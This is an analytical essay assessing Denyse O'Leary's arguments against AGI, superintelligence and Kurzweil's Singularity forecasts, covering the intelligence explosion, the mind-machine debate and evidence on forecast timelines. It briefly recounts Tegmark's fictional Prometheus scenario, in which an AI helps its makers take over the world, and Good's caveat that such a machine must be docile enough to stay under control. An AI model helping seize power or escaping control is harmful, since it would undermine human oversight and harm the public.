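# Denyse O'Leary's skepticism about superintelligence, the Singularity and AGI predictions

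## Who Denyse O'Leary is and which forecasts she disputes

Denyse O'Leary (born 1950) is a Canadian freelance journalist who writes about science and religion. She advocates intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent cause explains features of life that biologists attribute to evolution. She also defends dualism, the view that the mind is not wholly physical. In her articles on artificial intelligence (AI), she rejects forecasts that machines will match or surpass human minds. Two of the best-known forecasters are the statistician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and human and machine intelligence to merge around 2045.

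O'Leary has a degree in English language and literature. She defends the idea of an immaterial soul in *The Spiritual Brain*, written with the neuroscientist Mario Beauregard, and *The Immortal Mind* (2025), written with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor. In *Uncommon IDiocy at Uncommon Descent*, Steven Novella (2008) answered two of her blog posts by complaining about her lack of a scientific background and her polemical style. Her arguments about AI do not depend on her view of evolution, so they should be judged on their merits and not dismissed because scientists reject intelligent design.

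### Where she writes and what she signs

O'Leary's articles on AI appear at Mind Matters, a site of news and commentary on human and machine intelligence. According to the site's *About* page, she edits the written part, while Robert J. Marks, an electrical and computer engineer at Baylor University, hosts the podcast. Marks also directs the site's publisher, the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. The center belongs to the Discovery Institute, a Seattle nonprofit that is the main institutional home of the intelligent-design movement. The institute announced the center in Mind Matters' *The Threat, Promise, and Limits of AI* (2018), which opens with the question of whether human beings are unique creatures or "meat-clad robots". Mind Matters reported that Marks read remarks by the intelligent-design theorist William Dembski at the launch that July.

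The mission statement in the Bradley Center's *About the Center* affirms "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism" and holds that computers cannot perform non-algorithmic operations, meaning those that no step-by-step procedure could achieve. It sets the center against both people who expect smart machines to save humanity and people who expect machines to replace it. O'Leary therefore writes for a publisher committed in advance to the conclusion she defends. This does not make the conclusion false, but it is a reason to check which experts and news she selects.

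Most of her writing is about subjects other than AI forecasts. Her author archive, Mind Matters' *Denyse O'Leary*, runs to at least 43 pages, typically with 17 to 20 articles each, or about 800 in total. Most of them cover neuroscience, animal minds and the failings of the media. On one page of twenty articles, only two touch on AI, and both concern how artists and writers will get paid. A later page has nothing on AI forecasts. Her early articles discuss them more. In the oldest, she challenges the physicist Max Tegmark's story of an AI that runs the world, and the chemist Peter Atkins's hope that artificial minds will understand consciousness even if people never do ("The proposition sounds a bit confused, no?"). A batch from around late 2019 includes two reports on a talk by Kurzweil and a piece on the idea of escaping the end of the Earth by digitizing ourselves.

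O'Leary makes her case about superintelligence in short commentaries, each prompted by someone else's book, talk or press release, rather than in a treatise. Anyone who combines them into a single argument makes it more systematic than she did.

Only work under O'Leary's own name can safely be counted as hers. Mind Matters keeps a separate archive for unsigned items under the name "News", and one of these, at Mind Matters' *News*, concludes that if intelligence essentially involves agency, then human-like general intelligence "is not attainable by computation alone". O'Leary may have written it, since she edits the site and, according to The Panda's Thumb's *Uncommon Descent is dead (or maybe undead)* (2023), wrote as "News" at Uncommon Descent, an intelligent-design blog that Dembski founded. But her use of that name there does not establish that she wrote the Mind Matters "News" items,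 some of which mention her in the third person. The site's short items, at Mind Matters' *Briefs*, also appear in the archive without authors' names, and the category page Mind Matters' *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)* features colleagues such as Dembski and Egnor.

Even that work needs some care, because she often reports other people's objections. In *Is Ray Kurzweil’s Singularity Now Nearer — or Impossible?*, her Mind Matters article on a 2019 conference panel, most of the arguments come from Marks and the computer scientists Oren Etzioni and George Montañez. She adds her own views between the quotations, writing for example that machines "don't think" and merely reflect the data that people feed them. Marks tells the panel that nobody can upload what is non-algorithmic, and O'Leary herself adds that human consciousness appears to be non-algorithmic.

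### Four terms that are easy to confuse

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that can do about the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can. *Superintelligence* means AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all such tasks. Both are levels of ability, and forecasters set them at different points. Sam Altman of OpenAI, quoted by Voices of VR, likens AGI to "a median human that you could hire as a co-worker" and reserves superintelligence for something smarter than all of humanity together. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines superintelligence as a machine at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

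The two may be closer in practice than their definitions suggest. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil points out that to pass for human in conversation, a program would have to hide its abilities, since instant answers to hard math questions would reveal that it was a machine. He expects that by the time AI has every ordinary human skill, it will be far better than the best humans in most fields.

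An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. It is one proposed route from AGI to superintelligence. A person could expect superintelligence to come slowly instead, through ordinary human research.

*The Singularity* has the least stable meaning of the four. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in 1983, and Chalmers uses it for the intelligence explosion itself. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, distinguishes the explosion, which is a process, from the singularity, which is the resulting break in human history. For Kurzweil, whose usage matters most for O'Leary, the Singularity is the merging of human and machine intelligence. Good describes machines leaving human intelligence far behind, while Kurzweil describes people advancing with the machines, so an objection to one account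 may not apply to the other.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good had served as chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argues that an intelligence explosion would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Chalmers leaves out this condition when he quotes the passage, but it appears in an extract from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Bookmate.

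Chalmers supplies the step that makes the process repeat. Suppose people build a machine, M1, that is more intelligent than any of them. M1 is then a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine more intelligent than the best they can design. Since they designed M1 itself, M1 can design a machine, M2, that is more intelligent than M1. The same reasoning applies to M2 and so on, provided that each machine does what it is capable of. Chalmers calls anything that might stop a machine or its makers from using that capacity a "defeater". A defeater could be a disaster such as a nuclear war, a lack of inclination, or a deliberate decision to prevent the capacity from being used.

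The argument has three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, it will soon be followed by AI more intelligent than any human, and that will soon be followed by superintelligence. Good's reasoning supports the third premise but is not quite enough to establish it. A series can rise forever and stay below a limit, as 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on never reaches 2. Similarly, if each improvement in AI is harder to make than the last, progress could continue forever without an explosion. The argument depends on the gains not shrinking in this way, which is partly a factual question about how hard it is to improve a very good design.

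A related argument is about speed. Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of designers' work, and that machines take over the designing. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so there would be infinitely many doublings in that time. Chalmers notes that this is physically impossible, but he argues that human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit, so speed may increase a great deal before the limit matters.

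None of this gives a timeline for the arrival of AGI or superintelligence. Good expected his machine by 2000. In 2010, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

Good also thought that building the machine would require a better understanding of the brain, of human thought, or of both. He believed that memory and meaning have a physical form in the brain, and had little doubt that the machine would have to embody them too. This is materialism, the view that the mind is wholly a product of physical processes, which a dualist would not accept. O'Leary's disagreement with Good starts with this assumption, before any question of an intelligence explosion.

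### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his dates on a trend he calls the law of accelerating returns. He claims that information technologies become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He sees Moore's law, the observation that transistors keep shrinking, as one part of a longer curve that began with electromechanical relays, and he expects the curve to continue in some new technology once transistors can shrink no further.

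His main evidence is a graph of how much computation a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he put the figure at 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion in the latest machines. He called this a 75-quadrillionfold increase, though his two figures imply about 19 quadrillion. The difference is only two doublings out of more than fifty, so the trend still holds. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps upward stand for equal multiplications, the points lie roughly on a straight line, with a doubling about every year and a half for more than eighty years. That regularity is impressive, and it has continued through several changes of technology.

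The step from the graph to AGI is weaker. Kurzweil told the program that matching a human takes about a trillion calculations per second, and that he expected this in 2029. Yet at 135 billion calculations per second for each dollar, a trillion costs about seven dollars. If computing power were all that was missing, human-level AI would have existed by the time of the interview. The date must depend on something else, and the obvious candidate is software. Chalmers made this objection in 2010, writing that the history of AI pointed to software as the bottleneck and that extrapolating from hardware was a poor guide. Kurzweil can answer that cheap computation lets researchers find the software, and he points to the language models of the early 2020s as a sign that they are finding it. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes 2029 a judgment about the pace of research, which the graph doesn't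 show.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning it would converse by text so well that nobody could tell it from a human. He has a bet on the outcome with Mitch Kapor, under rules that Kurzweil describes as much harder than other versions of the test. In the 2024 interview, he said the 1999 prediction also covered AGI. He first gave 2045 as the date for the Singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In June 2024 he still stood by both dates, though he said the 2029 milestone would probably come early.

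Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 also requires much more than his forecast for 2029. He expects people to connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and this to have extended human minds many millions of times over by 2045. He uses "singularity" as a metaphor for a change too large to understand in advance, not to mean that anything becomes infinite. The 2045 forecast will come true only if AI, brain interfaces and nanotechnology all advance far enough and people want the result, so someone could easily accept the 2029 forecast and still find this one fanciful.

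### Where O'Leary parts from the forecasters

Her disagreement with them comes down to three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

O'Leary holds that a machine cannot have a mind, which would rule out superintelligence if superintelligence needs one. Chalmers tries to avoid the issue by measuring intelligence entirely by what a system does. He argues that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. By that measure, O'Leary's objection has force only if something in the outputs depends on a mind that no machine can have.

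O'Leary regards the forecasts as hype whose dates keep getting pushed back. This objection doesn't depend on her dualism, since a materialist can distrust Kurzweil's dates just as much. Even if a forecast gets the year wrong, the event it predicts may still happen.

O'Leary maintains that chatbots, the conversational programs that persuaded many people that AGI was close, have reached a hard limit. Whether they have is the most testable of the three questions, because if she is right, there should be tasks at which chatbots keep failing however much data and computing power their makers add.

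## Her argument that a machine cannot have a mind

O'Leary makes this argument in pieces, spread over articles, interviews and the two books she co-wrote. Assembled, it runs roughly like this:

1. Matching the human mind takes understanding, abstract thought and choice.
2. These powers are immaterial, or at least non-algorithmic.
3. Computers only compute, and computation cannot produce such powers.
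4. So no computer can equal a human mind, let alone surpass one.

O'Leary herself claims that these powers are immaterial. In the Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity's *A Science-Based Case for the Immortality of the Human Soul*, she distinguishes movement, sensation, memory and emotion, which she considers material powers of the brain that animals share, from abstract thought and moral choice, which she considers immaterial and unique to humans. She traces this view to Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. "Non-algorithmic" is more Marks's term than hers, and she says only that human consciousness appears to be non-algorithmic.

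In June 2025, the host of the podcast Intelligent Design the Future asked O'Leary whether AI might one day have a soul. She answered that a computer cannot think anything that ones and zeros cannot express.

The opening premise is partly a reconstruction. O'Leary does write that computation is not in itself intelligence, but the forecasters define general intelligence by the range of tasks a system can do, and she does not show that every such task requires understanding. The reconstruction also adds the words "let alone surpass", which imply that a machine must equal a mind before it can outdo it, although a crane can lift more than any person without having muscles.

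Being immaterial is also different from being non-algorithmic, so evidence for one is not yet evidence for the other. A non-physical mind might still follow a step-by-step procedure, and the physicist Roger Penrose thinks that the brain does something non-algorithmic by purely physical means.

### Tegmark, Atkins and Clark

Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* opens with a story in which programmers called the Omegas build an AI named Prometheus, which makes hit films and helps them take over the world. In Mind Matters' *How AI could run the world* (2018), O'Leary objects that Tegmark never accounts for the machine's desires. She asks why it would have a plan at all, leaving aside how it could form one. She argues, correctly, that computing power alone gives it no reason to have one.

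But the story can start without the machine wanting anything. In the extract published by Nautilus, the Omegas choose the first target, an Amazon marketplace where people earn money for small chores such as transcribing audio. They have Prometheus write a separate program for each type of chore it can handle, which is about half of them. O'Leary's question seems to need the premise that goals require a sense of self, which her colleague Brendan Dixon supplies in Mind Matters' *Can an AI Really Develop a Mind of Its Own?* (2025). This premise is plausible if a goal is a felt desire, but if a goal is only a result toward which a system reliably steers, a chess program already has one.

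O'Leary's aside about the films is sharper. Prometheus learns to make films by watching a few hundred of them, and she remarks that, unlike human authors, it apparently need not experience life to understand it. Here she identifies a feature of the output, the film's quality, that might depend on its maker having experienced life. Her argument needs points of this kind, but she doesn't develop this one.

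Atkins hopes that artificial minds will explain consciousness. In *Could AI Understand the Universe?* (Mind Matters, 2018), O'Leary objects that people would first have to build a conscious machine without knowing what consciousness is. This is a fair complaint about Atkins's confidence, but people sometimes build things they cannot yet explain, such as steam engines, which ran for more than a century before thermodynamics explained them.

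She also asks how anyone would know that the machine had understood the universe. If its answer sounded like one side of a dispute among cosmologists, why should the other side believe it? I think she is right that a machine's answer would settle little on questions like that. Much of science and engineering is different, because people can check a proof or test a design that they could never have found themselves.

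The philosopher Andy Clark thinks the brain is a computer. He told the interviewer Robert Lawrence Kuhn in 2024 that the real question is what kind, and answered that it is a probabilistic machine whose work is closely tied to moving a body. O'Leary replies in Mind Matters' *When the Computer Tried Being a Mind, It Almost…* (2024) that nothing in the steps a computer takes to work through a problem would generate mental states, and that a computer no more understands the problem than a watch knows the time.

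Clark could say the same of neurons. Nothing in the firing of a single neuron looks like a thought, yet he holds that enough neurons, suitably arranged, make a mind. O'Leary would reject that too, which makes her consistent but means her objection will mostly persuade people who already doubt that brains produce minds.

In her article, O'Leary also concedes that the lack of a mind is one of the things that make computers useful, since a tool with no self will not demand attention or argue. If so, mindlessness does not in itself make a machine worse at its work. Clark observes that people, unlike most computers, gain from printing out their ideas and looking at them again, and O'Leary calls this "the mind at work". Language models now write out their working and read it back, so either they have some of what she meant, or the habit was never a good sign of a mind.

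### What *The Immortal Mind* adds

O'Leary's book with Egnor has a chapter on AI. According to Catholic Insight's friendly review, *The Immortal Mind* (2025), they argue that a computer could never be a mind because it cannot "transcend" itself. They also hold, according to the Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity's favorable *Book Review*, that abstract reasoning cannot arise solely from matter. If that premise is true, their conclusion about AI follows almost immediately, so their argument depends almost entirely on it.

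O'Leary believes a machine cannot have a mind partly because the objects of abstract thought are immaterial. In the podcast she gives the number seven as an example, along with truth, beauty and goodness. But a pocket calculator made of plastic and silicon adds sevens correctly. Egnor's answer, in *Neurosurgeon Outlines Why Machines Can’t Think* (2018), is that meaning is the hallmark of human thought and indifference to meaning is the hallmark of computation. On this view the calculator only manipulates symbols, and the person reading the display is the one who thinks about seven. This position is coherent, but it doesn't make the calculator's answer any less correct.

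Her remark about ones and zeros has a similar weakness. Ones and zeros can encode any text, including any theorem, battle plan or chip design that a person could write down, though they may fail to capture the experience of having the thought. O'Leary adds that even if the mind were simply what the brain does, the brain works on different principles from a computer, so there would be things a computer could not do. The principles do differ, but different methods often reach the same result, and she does not say which results a computer could not reach.

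The book's main evidence comes from neuroscience, including split-brain surgery. Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that joins the two halves of the cortex, to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Egnor performed this operation on a man who told him a few days later that he felt like the same person. Reedings' *394 Immortal Mind* (2025) quotes the book's conclusion that such patients have "split perception but unified consciousness". O'Leary and Egnor reason that if the brain made the mind, dividing the brain should divide the mind. O'Leary repeats Egnor's comparison that his computer wouldn't work if he sawed it in half.

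Neuropsychologists answer that "split brain" is a misleading name. The operation separates the two halves of the cortex, but the midbrain, brainstem and other deep structures stay whole and keep carrying signals between the two sides. Someone who thinks the brain produces the mind would therefore expect a good deal of unity to survive. O'Leary knows of this reply, but told the podcast that she would let people argue it if they wanted, and that nobody had come up with a convincing explanation. She dismisses the reply too quickly, because her inference depends on the brain having really been divided.

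The comparison with a computer is also weaker than it looks, because engineers routinely delete a large share of the connections in an artificial neural network with little loss of performance. Even if the split-brain argument succeeded completely, it would show that human minds are more than brains, but not how much a machine without a mind could do.

### Marks, Ewert and the halting problem

O'Leary's colleagues make a more technical argument for her conclusion. In Mind Matters' *Minding the Brain Bingecast* (2025), Marks says that if people are "computers made out of meat", AI should be able to equal and surpass them, but that if dualism is true, "this can't be done".

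Neither half of this argument is secure. The philosopher John Searle believed that brains cause minds but denied that running a program could be enough to produce one. Chalmers, whom O'Leary describes as a dualist, holds that consciousness is something beyond the physical facts, but he expects that a machine organized like a brain would have it. A follower of Aquinas can reply that a rational soul belongs only to a living human body, but dualism alone does not imply this.

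Marks's own argument is based on the limits of algorithms. Computers carry out algorithms, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do certain things. He believes that much of human life is also beyond what algorithms can do. According to Mind Matters' *Brain Surgeon Shows Why AI Can Never Become Human* (2025), his book *Non-Computable You* (2022) lists at least sixteen non-computable features of the mind, including love, fear, grief and hope. His claim about uploading follows from this, because uploading a mind means turning it into something a computer can run, which would leave out any non-algorithmic part.

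In Mind Matters' *Consciousness Can’t Be Uploaded as AI?* (2025), O'Leary argues that a computer holding someone's memories would contain a simulation, perhaps a good one, but "not a surviving self". She says that even readers who do not believe in an immortal mind should see that memories apart from a living person are just data. This is a serious objection to Kurzweil's hope of outliving his body. It has no force against Good's argument, since an accurate enough simulation of a brilliant engineer would still design machines.

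The standard example of something no algorithm can do is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing's 1936 work led to the proof that no program can answer this correctly in every case. It goes like this:

1. Suppose that such a program exists, and call it H. Given the text of any program and an input, H always outputs the right answer, "stops" or "runs forever".
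2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program, D runs H to find out what that program would do with its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
4. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right. So H cannot exist.

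The proof that no program can solve the halting problem is beyond dispute, but it limits AI only if people can solve it, and there is no sign that they can. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upward and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach raised the underlying question in 1742, and for more than 250 years no mathematician could say whether such a program would stop. The proof also does not connect the halting problem with love or grief, so Marks would need a separate argument to show that grief is non-computable.

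The best-known attempt to show that human reasoning itself goes beyond algorithms starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem covers any set of formal rules that a computer could apply, that can handle basic arithmetic and that is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, that is true but that the rules cannot prove. In effect, G states that the rules do not prove G. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates people from machines. He claimed that he could find the G of any machine proposed as a model of his mind and see that it is true, while the machine could not prove it.

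The usual reply is that Lucas can see that G is true only if he knows that the machine's rules are consistent. Inconsistent rules prove every statement, including G, and then G is false. If the machine is a model of Lucas, he has to know that his own reasoning is consistent, and nobody is known to be a consistent reasoner. People hold contradictory beliefs and find errors in proofs they once accepted. Lucas can safely claim only that *if* the rules are consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. Penrose has developed more elaborate versions of the argument, but the computer scientist William Rapaport observes in *Will AI Succeed?* that none has been as generally accepted as the halting problem.

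Winston Ewert, another contributor to the site, argues against the intelligence explosion itself. According to Mind Matters, he holds that an algorithm can construct only algorithms less sophisticated than itself, and that AI therefore cannot create an intelligence greater than its own, which makes Kurzweil's Singularity impossible.

Something like this is true in one sense. If program A, running with no outside input, writes program B, then "run A, then run whatever it wrote" is a program hardly longer than A that does everything B does. By that measure, B contains almost nothing new. But an intelligence explosion does not require this kind of novelty. A short learning program can start out playing Go at random and, by playing against itself, produce a player that beats every human, even though that player was implicit in the learning program from the start. AI systems also take in data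 and the results of experiments, so they are not limited to what their first program contained.

Mind Matters describes Ewert as arguing that human cognition can be reduced to a sophisticated algorithm, which Marks denies. O'Leary sides with Marks on this, so she cannot simply combine their arguments.

### Whether superintelligence needs a mind

Good believed that memory and meaning are physical, but his feedback loop needs only a machine that produces better designs than people do.

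In *The Singularity*, Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't need the word "intelligence". It needs some self-amplifying capacity, meaning that a system with more of it is correspondingly better at creating systems that have it. Skill at designing AI is the obvious candidate. The argument that each machine can create a better one then works as before. Other abilities, such as scientific or strategic skill, would also rise if they are correlated with that skill. Chalmers doesn't assume at any step that any of the systems understands or feels anything.

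In his best-known thought experiment, from *Minds Brains Programs*, Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, a language he does not know. He has rules in English for matching one set of symbols with another by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to hand back symbols that they read as sensible answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that the program lets him pass a test for understanding Chinese although he "does not understand a word" of it. Searle concludes that no computer understands Chinese merely by running such a program, since it has nothing that he lacks.

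Many philosophers reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. O'Leary can side with Searle here, and his conclusion is very close to what she wrote about Clark. But Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If someone asked the room how to design a better computer chip, and the rules were good enough, it would produce an excellent design. Searle's argument therefore supports her claim that machines lack minds, but it gives no reason to expect them to be less capable as a result.

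Chalmers's reply measures intelligence by behavior, which makes consciousness irrelevant to the definition but does not show that a machine without a mind would behave in the required way. For that he relies chiefly on the argument that the brain is itself a machine, which people could in time copy closely enough to get the same behavior. O'Leary would deny this, because she thinks an immaterial mind reasons and makes choices that affect what people say and do. If so, a copy of the brain alone would lack something that affects behavior. Her dualism can therefore be relevant even under Chalmers's definition, since it implies that there should be work only minds can do.

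To rule out superintelligence in Chalmers's sense, she would have to say what that work is. It would have to be a task whose results other people can inspect and that matters for designing AI or for outperforming people in general. She would also have to show that a machine cannot reach the same results another way, such as by learning from the enormous amount that people have already written. Non-computability alone would not show this, because a program can store any finite list of questions and answers, so some possible program could match any finite stretch of human behavior. She would need to argue that such programs are too large or too hard to find.

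If abstract thought is the immaterial power that sets humans apart, as O'Leary argues, machines should do worst at the most abstract work. Mathematics is the natural test because it deals only with abstractions and its proofs can be checked line by line. AI systems now produce original mathematical proofs.

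## Her argument that the forecasts are hype and keep slipping

O'Leary engaged most closely with a forecaster in October 2019, when Kurzweil spoke by video to COSM, a technology conference that the Bradley Center sponsored. She wrote one article on his talk and another on the panel that responded to him. COSM's website reprints the first, Mind Matters' *Tech pioneer Ray Kurzweil*, under the byline "Mind Matters News", but O'Leary's author archive lists it as hers.

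### Kurzweil's talk

Kurzweil told the audience that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, had started with no information about the game and could beat every human after three days. "Even the very best human is just another notch to pass," he said. He repeated his 2029 date for the Turing test and said computers would have common sense by then. He also said that a machine able to pass the test would have abilities far beyond those of humans.

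Kurzweil also described loading everything his late father had written into Talk to Books, a Google program that answered questions with passages from books. He found the results "maybe more compelling than when he was alive". O'Leary replied that a dead author can no longer correct a reader who misunderstands him or develop his thinking, so what remains is "a record, not a life". She was right about Talk to Books, which could only find sentences the father had already written. A language model trained on the same papers could compose new sentences and answer follow-up questions, but nobody could check whether the father would have agreed with them. Even if Kurzweil is wrong about his father, his forecast for 2029 could still be right.

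O'Leary was just as doubtful about uploading the living. She asked whether technology could deliver immortality in a universe governed by entropy, the tendency of ordered things to run down. This objection is weak, because entropy rules out living forever but not living for ten thousand years. She made a better point about a proposal that requires the uploader to kill the customer, who could then, she joked, attend his own funeral as an AI. The problem behind the joke is real, because if the procedure left the original alive, two beings would share one past, and the one in the body would still face death.

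Her best argument against the forecasts takes up only a few lines near the end. Kurzweil's admirers point to his successful predictions. O'Leary answers that bold predictions made "on the upswing of a historic trend" tend to succeed, and that equally convincing ones fail on the downswing. An analyst who predicts every year that house prices will rise will be right twenty times in a twenty-year boom, but that is almost no evidence that he can see a crash coming. Similarly, a man who predicts ever more powerful computers during decades of rapid growth in computing will build up an impressive record.

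This warning applies to any trend at any time. O'Leary suggests that Big Tech might already be making no progress even if industry reports don't show it, but she doesn't say how anyone could recognize the downswing. The upswing continued, and ChatGPT appeared three years later. She also wonders whether the big technology companies will collapse before the Singularity arrives. That matters less than it seems to, because other companies can take over a technology when its first owners fail.

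### The panel and the trouble with exponentials

The panel's best-known skeptic was Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Mind Matters reported his warning that "if we extrapolate exponentials, we can be exponentially wrong."

He meant that a modest mistake about the doubling time leads to an enormous mistake about the result. From 2019 to 2045, a quantity that doubles every year grows by a factor of 2²⁶, or about 67 million, while one that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 2¹³, or about 8,000. After two years the faster curve is only twice as high as the slower one, but by 2045 it is about 8,000 times as high.

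The same mistake has a much smaller effect on a predicted date. Suppose a milestone requires 8,000 times the computing power of 2019. It would arrive in 2032 if computing power doubled every year and in 2045 if it doubled every two years. A forecaster who chose the wrong rate would be off by thirteen years, which is embarrassing but would hardly show that the milestone was a fantasy. Etzioni's warning is much more serious if the growth stops, because computing power might then never reach the required level.

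Galeon and Reedy (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, quote Kurzweil as saying that people will by then multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold". A speaker in a transcript from the Computer History Museum (2013) explains that thirty doublings lead to a billion. But Kurzweil's graph of computing per dollar shows a doubling about every year and a half. At that rate, fewer than nineteen doublings would fit between 2017 and 2045, multiplying computing per dollar by about 400,000. The remaining factor of more than two thousand would have to come from better software, more spending or something else. It is also unclear how anyone would measure effective intelligence.

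Etzioni also warned, "Don't mistake a clear view for a short distance." This is good advice for anyone who can describe a technology in detail and so feels it must be close. His examples are less convincing now. He asked what the program that taught itself chess had done lately, and expected most people to sense a problem if a company announced an artificial scientist. AI systems now prove new theorems, so such an announcement would sound much less odd.

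Montañez objected to Kurzweil's account of AlphaGo Zero because, although the program had no human games to learn from, people had written in the rules and made winning the goal. O'Leary adds that the goal is the programmers' "baby". They are right that the goal came from people, but the programmers did not supply the skill, and someone who wants better AI can give a program that goal too.

Montañez's remarks can support a stronger objection. In Go, a few lines of code can determine who has won, so the program can play millions of games and learn from every result. Nobody can write a comparable test for a good school or a wise foreign policy. Montañez's own example of what can go wrong was Amazon's hiring system, which turned out to be biased against women. If much human work lacks a reliable score, success at Go is weak evidence that AI will soon do all of it. This is a reason to expect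 AI to take longer, but it doesn't suggest that the work is impossible for a machine.

Marks compared the Singularity to the homunculus, the artificial human that alchemists hoped to make. He said such pursuits discredited alchemy as people came to understand nature better, and he predicted that history would remember the Singularity the same way. He assumes what he needs to show. Alchemists never made a homunculus that could do even part of a person's thinking, but programs already do many tasks that once required a human. An unsigned version of the panel report, Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil’s Singularity Nearer or Still Impossible?*, gives a reason for the comparison, which is that many predictions fail because the changes they require are "of nature, not of scale". That might be true of AI, but it depends on whether machines lack something that matters for their performance, which is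 the question in the argument about minds.

### Uploading as an apocalyptic vision

In March 2020, O'Leary wrote about mind uploading again in Mind Matters' *Are We Doomed Unless We Get Ourselves Digitized?* She was responding to the journalist George Dvorsky, who had proposed in Gizmodo that humanity could escape its growing risks by moving into supercomputers scattered across the galaxy. He suggested that one computer might hold an entire civilization and that trillions of people might live as digital copies of brains.

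O'Leary reasonably asks why anyone would want the future Dvorsky describes. She writes that he offers no goal except to exist indefinitely as a string of code, and she cannot see who such a civilization would be preserving itself for. She contrasts his plan with the small improvements that AI actually brings, such as better artificial limbs and techniques for reading burnt scrolls.

She then offers an explanation of its appeal. Popular science culture used to expect extraterrestrials to land and either enslave humanity or make it wise. She suggests the supercomputer has now taken their place, in "a tale of the invented god". She thinks the people who call uploading impossible are probably right, but she cares more about whether the vision answers a cultural need by reflecting "the inner turmoil of the day".

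She may be right about the appeal, but a belief can meet an emotional need and still be true. People had wanted to fly for thousands of years before anyone built an airplane. Her explanation could also apply to the belief that humans are unique and have immortal souls, which meets a need at least as old. O'Leary doesn't challenge an easier target that she quotes, Dvorsky's claim that each new doomsday scenario raises the odds of self-destruction "by orders of magnitude". If the chance began at one in a thousand, three tenfold increases would make destruction certain.

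An unsigned Mind Matters article from the same month, *Is Moore's Law Over?* (2020), calls the belief that humans will merge with computers by 2045 "perhaps immune to the mere march of events". That may be true of some of Kurzweil's admirers, but Kurzweil has published dates and bet on one of them, so events can prove him wrong.

### Whether the dates have slipped

O'Leary asserts that the forecasts are hype but offers little evidence that they keep slipping. Her articles on COSM and on uploading do not name a forecast that failed to come true on time, or a forecaster who moved a date. Her colleague Gary Smith, an economist, provides that kind of evidence.

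In Mind Matters' *The AI Hype Machine Just Rolls On, Living on Exhaust* (2024), Smith quotes two founders of AI research. In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1970, Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Both were badly wrong. Smith adds Elon Musk's guess in spring 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Musk's evidence was a graph of computing capacity, which Smith points out does not show any breakthroughs in software. A businessman offered to bet Musk $10 million that he was wrong, though Smith doubted that anyone could write rules for the bet without loopholes.

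A few famous failures could be a biased sample. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. In more than a third of them, the predicted arrival was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whenever that was. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. These results are the best evidence for slippage because they suggest that many forecasters choose a date near enough to be exciting but far enough away that nobody will soon hold them to it.

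Kurzweil doesn't fit this pattern. He has kept to 2029 since 1999, when it was thirty years away, and it is now three years away. He has also kept to 2045, though the gain he promises has changed from a billionfold in 2017 to "many millions" in his 2024 book. The book was delayed. In her report on his talk, O'Leary said it was expected in June 2020, but Science Friday was discussing its publication in June 2024.

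Forecast dates have generally moved earlier since 2021, contrary to O'Leary's complaint that they keep slipping. The research group AI Impacts asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Johnson (2025) recalls that a survey he cited in 2021 gave an average date for AGI of around 2100, whereas by October 2025 most experts expected it within 15 years. A blog post, *The Ghost in the Goalpost*, reports that the median forecast on the site Metaculus in early 2026 was November 2033. The comparison is rough because the people and the questions differ between sources.

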